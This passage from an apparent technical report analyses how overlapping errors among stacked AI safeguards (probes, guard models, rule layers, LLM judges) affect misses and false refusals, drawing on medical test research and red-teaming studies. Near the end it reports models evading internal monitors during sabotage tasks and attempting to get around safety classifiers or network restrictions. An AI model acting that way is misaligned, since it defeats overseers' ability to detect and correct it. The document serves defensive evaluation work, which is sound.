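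Under the confirmation rule, the false-positive rate is f₁₂ itself, so it can vary as widely as the joint miss rate does under the veto rule. For 10,000 benign cases and two layers that each flag 100 of them, the results are:

| Benign cases both layers flag | φ | Blocked under the veto rule | Blocked under the confirmation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.01 | 200 | 0 |
| 1 (independent errors) | 0 | 199 | 1 |
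| 41 | 0.40 | 159 | 41 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Each additional false positive that the classifiers share removes one wrongly blocked request under the veto rule and adds one under the confirmation rule. Suppose every wrongly blocked request costs the developer $5 in support. If φ rises from 0 to 0.40, the cost falls from $995 to $795 under the veto rule and rises from $5 to $205 under the confirmation rule.

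The range of possible combined false positive rates under the veto rule widens as developers add layers. Ten layers that each flag 1% of benign cases could together flag from 1% to 10% of them, and would flag 9.6% if their errors were independent.

In a cascade, the second layer's verdicts matter only for the cases that the first layer escalates. The second stage of Claude Code's command classifier reduced false positives from 8.5% to 0.4%, so it also flagged about one in twenty of the calls that the first stage had wrongly flagged. To tell whether this overlap is more than chance, Anthropic would also have to run the second stage on calls that the first stage passed. In Cunningham and colleagues' production system, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system refused 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. That system averages the two layers' scores for escalated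 exchanges, so a refusal doesn't always mean that both layers would have flagged the exchange.

### Dependent tests in medicine

Doctors and vets combine imperfect tests in the same two ways. In *parallel testing*, a patient counts as positive if either test is positive, as under the veto rule. In *serial testing*, both tests must be positive, as under the confirmation rule. Medical researchers usually report *sensitivity*, which is 1 minus the miss rate, and *specificity*, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate.

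For tests with specificities Sp₁ and Sp₂, *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of an intestinal disease in sheep, uses these formulas:

parallel specificity = Sp₁Sp₂ + c

serial specificity = 1 − ((1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂) + c).

Here c is the covariance between the two tests' results among healthy animals, and f₁ and f₂ are the tests' false-positive rates. Replacing each specificity with 1 minus the false-positive rate gives a combined false-positive rate of f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ − c for parallel testing and f₁f₂ + c for serial testing. A positive covariance therefore lowers the parallel rate and raises the serial rate by the same amount. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) credits Vacek with introducing this use of covariances in 1985.

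Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000) state in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* that positive dependence between two tests' specificities makes serial testing less specific than independence would predict. Positive dependence between their sensitivities likewise makes parallel testing less sensitive than predicted.

A developer who finds that two layers share many misses can't conclude that they also share false positives. *Log-linear and logistic modeling of dependence among diagnostic tests* (2000) examines tests for three diseases of pigs and cattle. Earlier work had found moderate to high dependence between the blood tests' sensitivities, but only sometimes between their specificities.

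#### Repeating a test for bowel cancer

Fanshawe and colleagues illustrate the effect with a laboratory test for traces of blood in stool, which doctors use to decide who needs a colonoscopy. They had two results each for 1,309 adults with symptoms, of whom 1,299 did not have bowel cancer:

| People without cancer | Second test positive | Second test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test positive | 63 | 66 | 129 |
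| First test negative | 48 | 1,122 | 1,170 |
| Total | 111 | 1,188 | 1,299 |

Sixty-three people had two false positives, compared with about 11 expected if the errors were independent (φ = 0.48). If doctors referred everyone with at least one positive result, they would refer 177 people without cancer, about 23% fewer than the roughly 229 expected with independent errors. If they required two positive results, they would refer 63 people without cancer, nearly six times as many as expected.

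This is the same test done twice, so it is more like running one layer twice than combining two different layers. The false positives probably overlap because some people bleed for reasons other than cancer and will test positive each time. Similarly, a benign request that mentions explosives can set off several layers.

The second test also found none of the cancers that the first had missed, although only ten patients had cancer. In this group, acting on a positive result from either test would have added 48 false positives and no detections compared with using the first test alone.

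#### When nobody has measured the overlap

According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, researchers often assume that medical tests' errors are independent, partly because manufacturers typically don't report how those errors depend on one another. Developers who buy guard models from different companies also lack this information about their models.

The largest possible covariance between two layers on benign inputs is the smaller specificity minus the product of the two specificities. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses this bound. If each layer has a 1% false positive rate, the bound is 0.99 − 0.9801 = 0.0099. At that covariance, the combined false positive rate under the veto rule, where either layer can block an input, is 1%, compared with 1.99% if the layers' errors are independent.

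Fanshawe and colleagues recommend trying several plausible correlations within the limits. Using only the first stool test's false-positive rate of 9.9%, they predicted the rate for two tests under the veto rule. They predicted 18.9% with no correlation, 16.6% with a correlation of 0.25, 14.4% with 0.50 and 12.2% with 0.75. The actual rate was 13.6%, so all three nonzero correlations gave a better prediction than assuming independence. Guessing is much riskier for the confirmation rule, because the predicted rate rises from about 1% to about 8% over the same range of correlations.

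### False positives that rules and judges share

Researchers have also compared older security tools on the same inputs. Yang cites two studies, by Bishop and colleagues in 2011 and Gashi and colleagues in 2013, that measured the benefit of combining antivirus engines. Network intrusion detectors such as Snort and Suricata compare traffic with lists of rules, so if both load the same rule, both will flag any harmless traffic that matches it.

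Measuring overlap in false positives requires benign inputs, which many test sets lack. Yang repeated the comparison of rules and judges on RedCode-Exec, a collection of risky scripts, but it contains only harmful cases, so the results cover only misses.

Yang reports one overlap in false positives, on 246 benign agent actions. The rule layer and the DeepSeek judge each wrongly flagged 17 of them, including 6 that both flagged. If their errors were independent, they would have shared about one. The correlation (φ) between their false positives is 0.31, much higher than the 0.06 that Yang found for the same pair's misses. Because of this overlap, the pair would block 28 benign actions under the veto rule instead of about 33, and 6 under the confirmation rule instead of about 1.

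The six false positives that DeepSeek shared with the rule layer were all harmless commands that looked like attempts to leak data or probe a network. Yang suggests that DeepSeek behaves partly like a pattern matcher on such commands. The other four judges each shared at most one false positive with the rule layer, so the overlap may be specific to DeepSeek.

Pooling two collections may also explain much of the overlap. All six shared cases come from the collection that covers cloud accounts and software deployment, which has 58 benign actions. DeepSeek wrongly flagged 13 of those 58, but only 4 of the 188 in the other collection. If all the rule layer's false positives were also among the 58, independent errors would produce nearly four shared cases. Yang rightly reports the result without drawing a conclusion from it.

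### Refusals that appear only in the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured false refusals for seven safeguards on Vicuna, an open-weight model, first separately and then together. They used 100 benign prompts written as counterparts to their harmful ones, and 400 from OR-Bench, a public collection for testing whether models refuse too much. They counted any benign prompt that got no answer as a false refusal, whether a safeguard blocked it or the model declined.

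Five of the safeguards only inspect text or activations, while the other two change how the model produces its response. The *priming prompt* is a system prompt that makes the model more likely to refuse. The *perturbation aggregator* makes four copies of the user's prompt, each with 10% of its characters changed, and has the model respond to all four. It then returns a refusal or an answer, whichever the model gave to most of the copies.

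| Configuration | Refused, matched benign prompts | Refused, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8% | 16% |
| Filter for improbable text | 8% | 16% |
| Filter for unusual tokens | 8% | 16% |
| Probe on an early layer | 15% | 17% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 20% | 31% |
| Probe on a middle layer | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Priming prompt | 39% | 86% |
| All seven, separate refusals combined | 60% | 90% |
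| All seven, if refusals were independent | 81% | 97% |
| All seven, run together | 83% | 99.5% |

Under the veto rule, the model's own refusals act as another layer. Without a probe, the model would have refused 8 of the 100 matched prompts. The middle-layer probe blocked 26, and only 26 went unanswered in total, so it must have blocked all 8 of those and added 18 false refusals. The early-layer probe blocked 7, and 15 went unanswered, so none of its blocks overlapped with the model's refusals.

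#### How much the separate refusals overlap

The safeguards separately refused a total of 60 different prompts, compared with the 81 expected if their refusals had been independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the safeguards reject many of the same benign prompts.

Much of this difference comes from the model's own refusals, though. Each safeguard's rate includes the 8 prompts that the model refuses on its own, and the independence calculation treats them as seven separate chances of a refusal. If we assume that those 8 go unanswered in every configuration and calculate independence only for the other 92, the prediction falls from 81 to about 68. By this estimate, about 13 of the 21 prompts between 60 and 81 reflect the model's own refusals, and only about 8 reflect overlap between the refusals that the safeguards add.

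#### Where the additional refusals come from

When the seven safeguards ran together, the stack refused 83 prompts. Sixty of these had also been refused in the separate runs, but the other 23 had not been refused with any single safeguard. Adding up the separate measurements could not have revealed those 23, even after correcting for overlap.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to the safeguards that change the model's answer. For example, the model might answer a harmless question about household chemicals when only the priming prompt is used, and might answer most of the garbled copies of that question when only the aggregator is used. In the full stack, the model receives each garbled copy together with the priming prompt, which makes it more likely to refuse. If it refuses three of the four copies, the aggregator returns a refusal.

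They also suggest that the probes read activations that the other safeguards have already altered. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the stack, in which the probes check the original prompt before either of those safeguards acts. The guard model cannot be the main cause either, because the assembled stack still refused 82 prompts without it, while the remaining safeguards, run separately, refused only 56 between them. Running just the priming prompt and the aggregator together on the same 100 prompts would test the explanation directly.

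The formula f₁ + f₂ − f₁₂ holds only if each layer gives the same verdict whether or not the other layer is present. A rule layer and a guard model that both check the original prompt meet this condition. Two layers that change the model's answer may not meet it, and together they can refuse benign prompts at a rate higher than f₁ + f₂.

The comparison also requires a model that answers most benign prompts on its own. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated it on Llama 2, which refused half of the matched prompts and 88% of the OR-Bench prompts without any safeguard. With the safeguards combined, it refused all 500 prompts. Each of the 100 matched prompts was already refused by at least one safeguard on its own, so the result cannot show how the safeguards interact.

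### Which benign cases to use

A false-positive rate always refers to a particular set of benign cases. The same stack can have very different rates on ordinary traffic, borderline requests and requests from specialists.

Testing on ordinary traffic shows how often most users will be wrongly refused. Cunningham and colleagues report a 0.05% refusal rate from a month of shadow deployment on real traffic, but some of those refusals may have been correct. If one query in 5,000 was harmful and the system refused all the harmful queries, wrongful refusals would make up 0.03% of traffic.

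Overlap is hard to measure when false positives are this rare. If two layers each flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, a sample of 10,000 contains about 10 flags from each. Even a sample of 100,000 would contain only about 100 flags from each, and if the layers were independent, there would be only about a 10% chance that they had any flags in common. Under the veto rule, developers don't need to estimate the overlap, because they can directly count the conversations that at least one layer flags.

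*Borderline requests*, such as the matched prompts and those in OR-Bench, are benign but resemble harmful ones. A few hundred of them produce enough false positives to compare layers, but the false-positive rates measured on them don't apply to ordinary users. Suppose 2% of a product's traffic is borderline, and the stack refuses 60% of it and 0.1% of everything else. The overall false-positive rate is then about 1.3%, and more than 90% of the wrongful refusals are of borderline requests.

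*Specialist users*, such as microbiologists and security engineers, may send borderline requests all day, and an average over all traffic can hide how often they are wrongly refused. If 1% of requests come from microbiologists and a stack wrongly refuses 5% of those, this adds only 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with external classifiers at the same refusal rate on WildChat, and the probe flagged more benign scientific requests. A developer who looked only at the WildChat rate would have thought they burdened users equally.

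The labels of borderline cases matter as much for false positives as for misses. A second person relabeled a collection of agent actions for Yang's study, and 21 of the 31 disagreements were about whether an action was benign or deserved a warning. None were about whether it was benign or deserved blocking. If the evaluator labels an action benign and two layers flag it because it deserves a warning, it will count as a shared false positive. Leaving such actions out, as Yang does, makes the counts more reliable but excludes some of the cases on which layers are most likely to disagree with users.

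### Thresholds on new data

With thresholds meant to flag about 1% of general instructions, the two probes of Alotaibi and Ahmed flagged these shares of benign prompts:

| Benign cases | Flagged by the middle-layer probe | Flagged by the early-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions used to set the threshold | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Counterparts to harmful prompts | 26% | 7% |
| OR-Bench | 15% | 1% |

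Judging by the original collection, the two probes together would flag at most 3.1% of benign prompts under the veto rule. For the benign counterparts to harmful prompts, the same formula gives between 26% and 33%. False positive rates this high matter far more than whether the probes' false positives overlap. The difference may arise because general instructions rarely mention dangerous subjects, while the counterparts do so by design. The two text filters flagged none of the counterparts, even though their thresholds were chosen in the same way, so the increase depends on the layer as well as the data.

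The rate can also fall on new data. One classifier that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused 0.1% of WildChat but only 0.038% of production traffic.

The false-positive rates of LLM judges can shift just as much. In one of Yang's collections of verdicts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 76 of 379 benign actions. In an earlier collection, a judge recorded as the same version flagged only 6. Yang had changed the instructions, the batch size and the way the judge received the actions, and cannot say which change mattered. Whatever the overlap, a veto stack flags every benign action that its judge flags, so a stack with this judge would have had a false-positive rate of at least 20% in the later collection and at least 1.6% in the earlier one.

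The human-written descriptions that Yang hid from the judges affect false positives as well as misses. DeepSeek wrongly flagged 13 of the 58 benign actions in the cloud and deployment collection when the descriptions were hidden, and 5 when they were shown.

False positives may change even when misses don't. Yang compared DeepSeek's verdicts with older verdicts from a version that wasn't recorded, with the descriptions shown both times. The miss rate was about 8% in both, but the false positive rate fell from 8.5% to 3.3%. The wording of the instructions also differed, so the model may not be the only cause. Developers who change a judge's model or prompt should repeat the tests on benign inputs as well as those on harmful ones.

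## Using the measurements to choose layers

To decide whether a layer belongs in a stack, a developer needs to know how many more harmful cases the stack would catch with it and how many more benign cases the stack would block. Under the veto rule, overlap in misses reduces the catches that a new layer adds, and overlap in false positives reduces the wrongful blocks. The same pair of layers can have a lot of one kind of overlap and little of the other, which gives four combinations:

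| | High false-positive correlation | Low false-positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Low miss correlation | Keep the layer. It catches many cases that the stack misses and blocks few more benign ones. | Keep the layer if its catches are worth the cost. It adds nearly all of its own false positives. |
| High miss correlation | The layer changes little. Keep it only for reasons other than accuracy, such as cost or outages. | Remove the layer or use it differently. It adds few catches and nearly all of its own false positives. |

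The table applies when the layers have similar error rates, because a layer that misses most harmful cases adds little even if its errors are independent.

Under the confirmation rule, the second layer should miss the same harmful cases as the first but flag different benign ones. A layer with a high miss correlation and a low false-positive correlation is therefore the best second stage for a cascade, although it is the worst addition to a veto stack. The best addition to a veto stack has the opposite correlations, and would be the worst second stage because it would add many misses and clear few wrongful blocks.

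### Choosing between two layers

Suppose layer A is already in place and the developer can add either B or C. The evaluator has run all three on 1,000 harmful and 10,000 benign cases:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 100 | 80 | 300 |
| Misses shared with A | | 60 | 30 |
| φ with A, harmful cases | | 0.64 | 0 |
| False positives | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| False positives shared with A | | 80 | 10 |
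| φ with A, benign cases | | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Misses of the veto stack with A | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| False positives of the veto stack with A | 100 | 120 | 290 |

C catches 70 of the 100 cases that A misses, while B catches only 40. A developer who compared only the layers' own error rates would still choose B, because it is much more accurate than C on both kinds of case. C also adds 190 false positives, compared with 20 for B.

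The better choice depends partly on how common harmful requests are. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, choosing C over B would stop 30 more harmful requests per million and wrongly block about 17,000 more benign ones, or about 570 for each additional harmful request stopped. If one in 100 is harmful, that ratio falls to about 56.

Under the confirmation rule, A and B together would miss 120 harmful cases and block 80 benign ones. A and C together would miss 370 harmful cases and block 10 benign ones. Adding C to A therefore has a much larger effect than adding B under either rule.

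#### Setting a common false-positive budget

C flags twice as many benign cases as A or B, so some of its added coverage may come from a looser threshold. Lowering A's threshold would also catch more attacks, without a second layer. To compare the options fairly, the developer has to reset the thresholds so that every option flags the same number of benign cases.

The effect can be calculated if we assume that every layer's scores follow a bell curve, that the correlation between the scores of A and B stays the same, and that A and C continue to miss cases independently. With the best thresholds for each budget, the options would miss roughly this many of the 1,000 harmful cases:

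| Option | Misses with 120 false positives | Misses with 290 false positives |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 88 | 43 |
| B alone | 70 | 33 |
| A and B | 60 | 28 |
| A and C | 61 | 25 |

At 120 false positives, the two pairs are practically equal. At 290, the pair with C misses about 3 fewer cases than the pair with B, compared with 30 fewer at the original thresholds. Most of C's apparent advantage came from its additional false positives. A developer who can accept 290 false positives could also use B alone, which would then miss only 33 cases, and avoid running a second layer.

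Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, so the developer should find these numbers by trying different thresholds on recorded scores. The developer should use separate cases for the final comparison, because the best of many settings will look better than it is on the cases used to choose it.

Rule layers and many LLM judges have no threshold to adjust. The developer can leave such a layer unchanged, count the false positives it adds, and use the rest of the false-positive budget to loosen the threshold on another layer.

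### Why a layer's own accuracy can mislead

Yang tested whether a layer's own miss rate predicts how much it adds to a stack. The four judges in the study (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models) can form four stacks of three. For each stack, Yang counted the harmful actions that the stack missed and a new layer caught, then added up the four counts. The strict count treats a request for human review as a miss, and the lenient count treats it as a catch.

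| New layer | Own miss rate, strict | Added catches, strict (each stack) | Added catches, lenient (each stack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 (17, 19, 22, 28) | 31 (3, 3, 3, 22) |
| Rule layer with extra cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 (17, 19, 22, 28) | 31 (3, 3, 3, 22) |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 (0, 3, 6, 13) | 21 (0, 0, 0, 21) |
| List of 50 blocked patterns | 85.7% | 9 (2, 3, 2, 2) | 2 (0, 0, 0, 2) |

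The rule layer and the average judge have almost the same miss rate, but under the strict count the rule layer added about four times as many catches. The list of 50 patterns misses six-sevenths of all harmful actions, but in one of the four stacks it added two catches and the fourth judge added none.

Improving a layer may not improve the stack. The extra cloud rules reduced the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, from 0.139 to 0.111, but none of the four stacks caught any more actions. On the collection that covers cloud accounts and software deployment, the new rules caught 15 more actions under the strict count, but each of the four judges already caught all 15. This is one set of rules tested mostly on one collection, so other new rules may well add coverage. The cloud rules would have been useful in a stack without judges.

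The rule layer's total of 86 catches counts some actions more than once. All four judges missed the same 19 actions, so every three-judge stack missed them too. The rule layer caught 17 of these, and counting them once for each of the four stacks accounts for 68 of its 86 catches. Calculating from the published counts gives 35 different actions for the rule layer and 22 for the fourth judge. The average gain per stack (21.5 catches against 5.5) is still the right comparison for a developer choosing a fourth layer, but the rule layer's average is based on fewer actions than its total suggests.

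The result also depends on how we count requests for review. Under the lenient count, the three stacks that include GPT-5.5 miss only five actions each. The rule layer catches three of those, and a fourth judge catches none. In the stack without GPT-5.5, the rule layer adds 22 catches and GPT-5.5 adds 21. With an older set of verdicts from the Claude judges, the rule layer added slightly fewer catches than the fourth judge under the lenient count (20 against 22), but far more under the strict count (68 against 21).

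Yang did not hold false positives equal in this comparison. Each judge in these stacks shared at most one of the rule layer's 17 false positives on 246 benign actions, so adding the rule layer to any three-judge stack would add at least 14 false positives on those actions. On the full set of 379 benign actions, the Claude judges wrongly flagged 4, 16 and 18, so each could add at most that many as the fourth judge. If every stack were allowed the same number of false positives, the rule layer's lead might be smaller.

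### Whether pairwise correlation can select layers

Yang recommends choosing layers that use different methods, screening combinations first with φ and n_mult, and then measuring the assembled stack. The screen is meant to identify promising combinations, not to predict how many attacks the stack will miss.

In support, Yang cites *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the study by Alotaibi and Ahmed. That version found φ between 0.30 and 0.75 for the fifteen pairs it could measure. It reported that selecting layers by φ produced the same stack as a step-by-step search through the full record of successful attacks, and it recommended φ for choosing layers.

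The current version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's paper no longer supports using the measurements to choose layers. They disclose that the automated attacks in an earlier version used the same sequence of random numbers against different safeguards. If two safeguards blocked nothing, the attacker repeated the same search against both, and the safeguards' records differed only where the grader was inconsistent. The test itself produced the high correlation between such safeguards. They now give every search its own random numbers and run the whole experiment three times.

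In the new results, φ ranges from 0.49 to 0.65 for the fifteen pairs without the guard model. The differences between pairs are small compared with the uncertainty of each estimate, and no pair clearly exceeds the repeat-run baseline, which is the correlation between two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model. The order of the pairs also changes when Alotaibi and Ahmed adjust for how easily the model answers each harmful request. Before the adjustment, φ is higher for the filter for improbable text and the middle-layer probe (0.58) than for the early-layer probe and the perturbation aggregator (0.55). After the adjustment, the values are 0.07 and 0.21, so the second pair appears to overlap more. They conclude that, with this sample and this attacker, a designer cannot use φ to identify which layers are near-substitutes.

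The two studies disagree less than their recommendations suggest, because pairwise correlation can separate very different groups of layers but needs far more data to rank similar ones. Yang compared a φ of about zero for pairs that included the rule layer with about 0.43 for pairs of judges, a difference large enough to detect with a few hundred harmful cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to rank pairs that differed by a few hundredths, using 100 harmful requests and an attacker who adapted to each safeguard.

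Even with enough data, φ may be misleading. On the cloud and deployment collection, the extra cloud rules raised the rule layer's φ with every judge. Under the lenient count, φ ranged from −0.01 to 0.18 before the rules were added and from 0.08 to 0.27 afterward. The new rules removed only misses that the judges already caught, so the number of actions that the rule layer and each judge both missed did not change. These shared misses became a larger fraction of the rule layer's misses, which raised φ. A developer who screened by φ would prefer the old rules, although the stack misses the same actions with either version.

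Calculating φ requires the same paired verdicts as counting added coverage, so a developer who has those verdicts can screen layers by added coverage directly. φ is then mainly useful for comparing pairs of classifiers from different studies or for understanding why a layer adds little.

### A procedure for selecting layers

Both studies support a procedure along these lines:

1. **Define an error and the combination rule.** An error can mean that a layer passed a harmful prompt, or that the model went on to give a harmful answer. The developer also decides whether a request for human review counts as a catch. Yang recommends reporting both counts when a layer often asks for review.

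2. **Collect paired verdicts.** Every candidate judges the same harmful and benign cases, with the instructions, batch size and model version that it will have in deployment. These details matter. When Yang had three judges rate about 100 actions each one at a time, 10% to 16% of the verdicts differed from those the same judges had given in batches of ten.

3. **Discard inactive layers.** The developer runs the same attack prompts on the model with no safeguards and removes any layer that does not change the outcome. A high block rate is not enough to show that a layer is active. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe of Alotaibi and Ahmed blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but its record of harmful answers still had a φ of 0.965 with that of the unprotected model, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The filter for unusual tokens blocked only 295, but many of those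 would have succeeded, and its φ was 0.52.

4. **Compare added coverage at equal cost.** The developer sets a common false-positive budget and a limit on delay and computation, then counts how many of the stack's misses each candidate catches. With seven candidates there are 127 possible stacks, and one table of verdicts is enough to count the joint misses of all of them, provided that no layer changes what another receives. The winner needs a fresh set of cases, since the best of 127 stacks will partly owe its position to luck.

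5. **Attack the assembled stack.** Attackers should work against all the layers together, and the developer should run benign requests through the same stack. Separate tests were too optimistic for Alotaibi and Ahmed, whose six safeguards without the guard model let through 57% of attacks instead of the predicted 47%.

6. **Repeat the measurements after changes.** A new threshold, prompt or model version can change which cases a layer misses, and so can a new kind of attack.

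The tests a developer has to repeat depend on each layer's input. When Alotaibi and Ahmed replaced Vicuna with Llama 2 as the protected model, the guard model and the two text filters still blocked the same share of prompts, because they never use the protected model. The middle-layer probe, which they retrained for the new model, went from blocking none of the optimised attack prompts to blocking 49% of them. Much of this change occurred because the attacker had more difficulty finding effective prompts for Llama 2.

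New attacks can change the choice of layers even if the stack stays the same. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main experiment, the guard model let through only 3% of attempts. A different attacker, a language model that rewrote its requests after reading the answers, got 19% past it with about a thirtieth as many trial prompts. A developer who had tested only the first attack would have overestimated the guard model, the strongest layer.

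An unannounced model change may also affect some kinds of case more than others. The provider that substituted an older version of one of Yang's judges used it on 79% of the harmful actions in the cloud and deployment collection, but on only 32% of those in the collection used to tune the rules. A difference between the two model versions could then be mistaken for a difference between two types of action.

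### The Constitutional Classifiers++ production system

Anthropic's production cascade of a probe and an external classifier is the last of four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compare:

| System | Computing cost relative to the first system | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
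| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Production cascade of a probe and an external classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

During shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the external classifier, and the system cost about 40 times less than the single classifier. Part of this saving came from a newer base model and a more efficient implementation, which Cunningham and colleagues had already used to cut the cost of the external classifier by a factor of three.

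Human attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. They found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to find. A weakness counted as serious if attackers could use it to get answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody found a method that worked for all eight questions.

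Cunningham and colleagues call the production system the most robust of the four, but the numbers are too small to establish that ranking. If it were only as robust as the separate input and output classifiers, a result at least this favourable would still occur about 15% of the time. The evidence that it is more robust than the other cascade is weaker still. The reduction in compute is much more certain, and the attack results give no sign that it made the system less robust.

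Overlap matters differently in the probe's two roles. When the probe decides which exchanges to escalate, it must miss very few harmful ones at a loose threshold, but it doesn't have to catch anything the classifier would miss. When the system averages the probe's and classifier's scores for an escalated exchange, a low correlation between them helps.

According to the security company NeuralTrust, the cyber safeguards on Claude Opus 5 also use this arrangement, with a probe that screens all traffic and a trained language model that checks the conversations the probe escalates.

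### What developers disclose about joint errors

A developer can disclose how much two layers' errors overlap without revealing any attacks. Each layer's miss rate and the joint miss rate, measured on the same harmful cases, are enough to show the overlap in misses. Three false-positive rates from the same benign cases are enough to calculate the shared false positives. Readers would also need to know the thresholds and where the cases came from.

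Some published results cover layers jointly. Anthropic's study of approval prompts in Claude Code reported how many of the dangerous commands missed by the classifier its testers caught. Kramár and colleagues at Google compared a cascade of a probe and a language model with the language model alone. Cunningham and colleagues attacked their production system as a whole, but their results do not separate attacks that the probe failed to escalate from attacks that the averaged score let through.

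Other figures describe one layer, or the whole system without separating its layers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports progress in training the model and describes a monitor that checks all of its tool use. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning and sometimes evades the company's internal monitors when instructed to carry out certain sabotage tasks. The overview does not give the share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses, so fewer flags could mean that the model misbehaves less or that the monitor detects less of its misbehaviour.

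A lack of reported failures does not fill this gap. An update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

A figure in the system card for Claude Opus 5 has the same problem. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, along with rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That figure excludes any attempts the monitoring missed.

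A combined rate also shows little about individual layers. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's post about that system card, reports that the safety classifiers were triggered 5% of the time on the FrontierBench benchmark, down from 42%. The drop could come from better classifiers, looser thresholds or a change in what they are supposed to block, and it does not show whether two classifiers would have flagged the same tasks.

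### When to keep a redundant layer

A layer that adds almost no coverage can still reduce the compute a stack uses, but only if its verdict determines whether another layer runs. Under the veto rule, a rule layer that checks actions before a judge saves a call to the judge only when it blocks an action, so blocking 1% of actions saves 1% of the calls. In a cascade, the first layer saves a call each time it passes a case. Anthropic's probe passes 94.5% of traffic without a call to the external classifier, so it would be worth keeping even if the classifier caught every attack that the probe catches.

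Redundant layers are also useful as backups. In the example with layers A, B and C, B shares most of A's misses, so it adds less coverage than C while A is working. If A stops working, B catches 920 of the 1,000 harmful cases and C catches only 700. At the original thresholds, adding B gives fewer misses on average than adding C only if A is unavailable more than 12% of the time. If an attacker waits for outages, B becomes the better choice at a lower rate of unavailability.

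Outages can affect the risky actions a judge is meant to catch. When Yang ran the Haiku judge on a public collection of risky scripts, the provider's filter stopped every response in four batches, so the judge returned no verdict on 40 scripts. A stack that treats a missing verdict as permission would let those scripts through, while one that treats it as a block would also stop harmless actions in the same batch. A rule layer on the developer's own computers could still give a verdict, but the same filter might also stop a second judge from that provider.

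A layer may also look redundant only because the test left out the attacks it was built for. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a filter for improbable text. It blocked none of the attack prompts in their main experiment, which read as fluent text, but it blocked every prompt that ended in a string of characters optimised by an older kind of attack. The guard model blocked 98% of those older attack prompts, so the filter adds at most 2 catches per 100 of them while the guard model is running. A developer might still keep the filter, because it added no false refusals on the study's benign prompts and would cover the older attack if the guard model failed. The case for keeping the priming prompt is much weaker, because it caused many false refusals and did not reduce the success of the fluent attacks.
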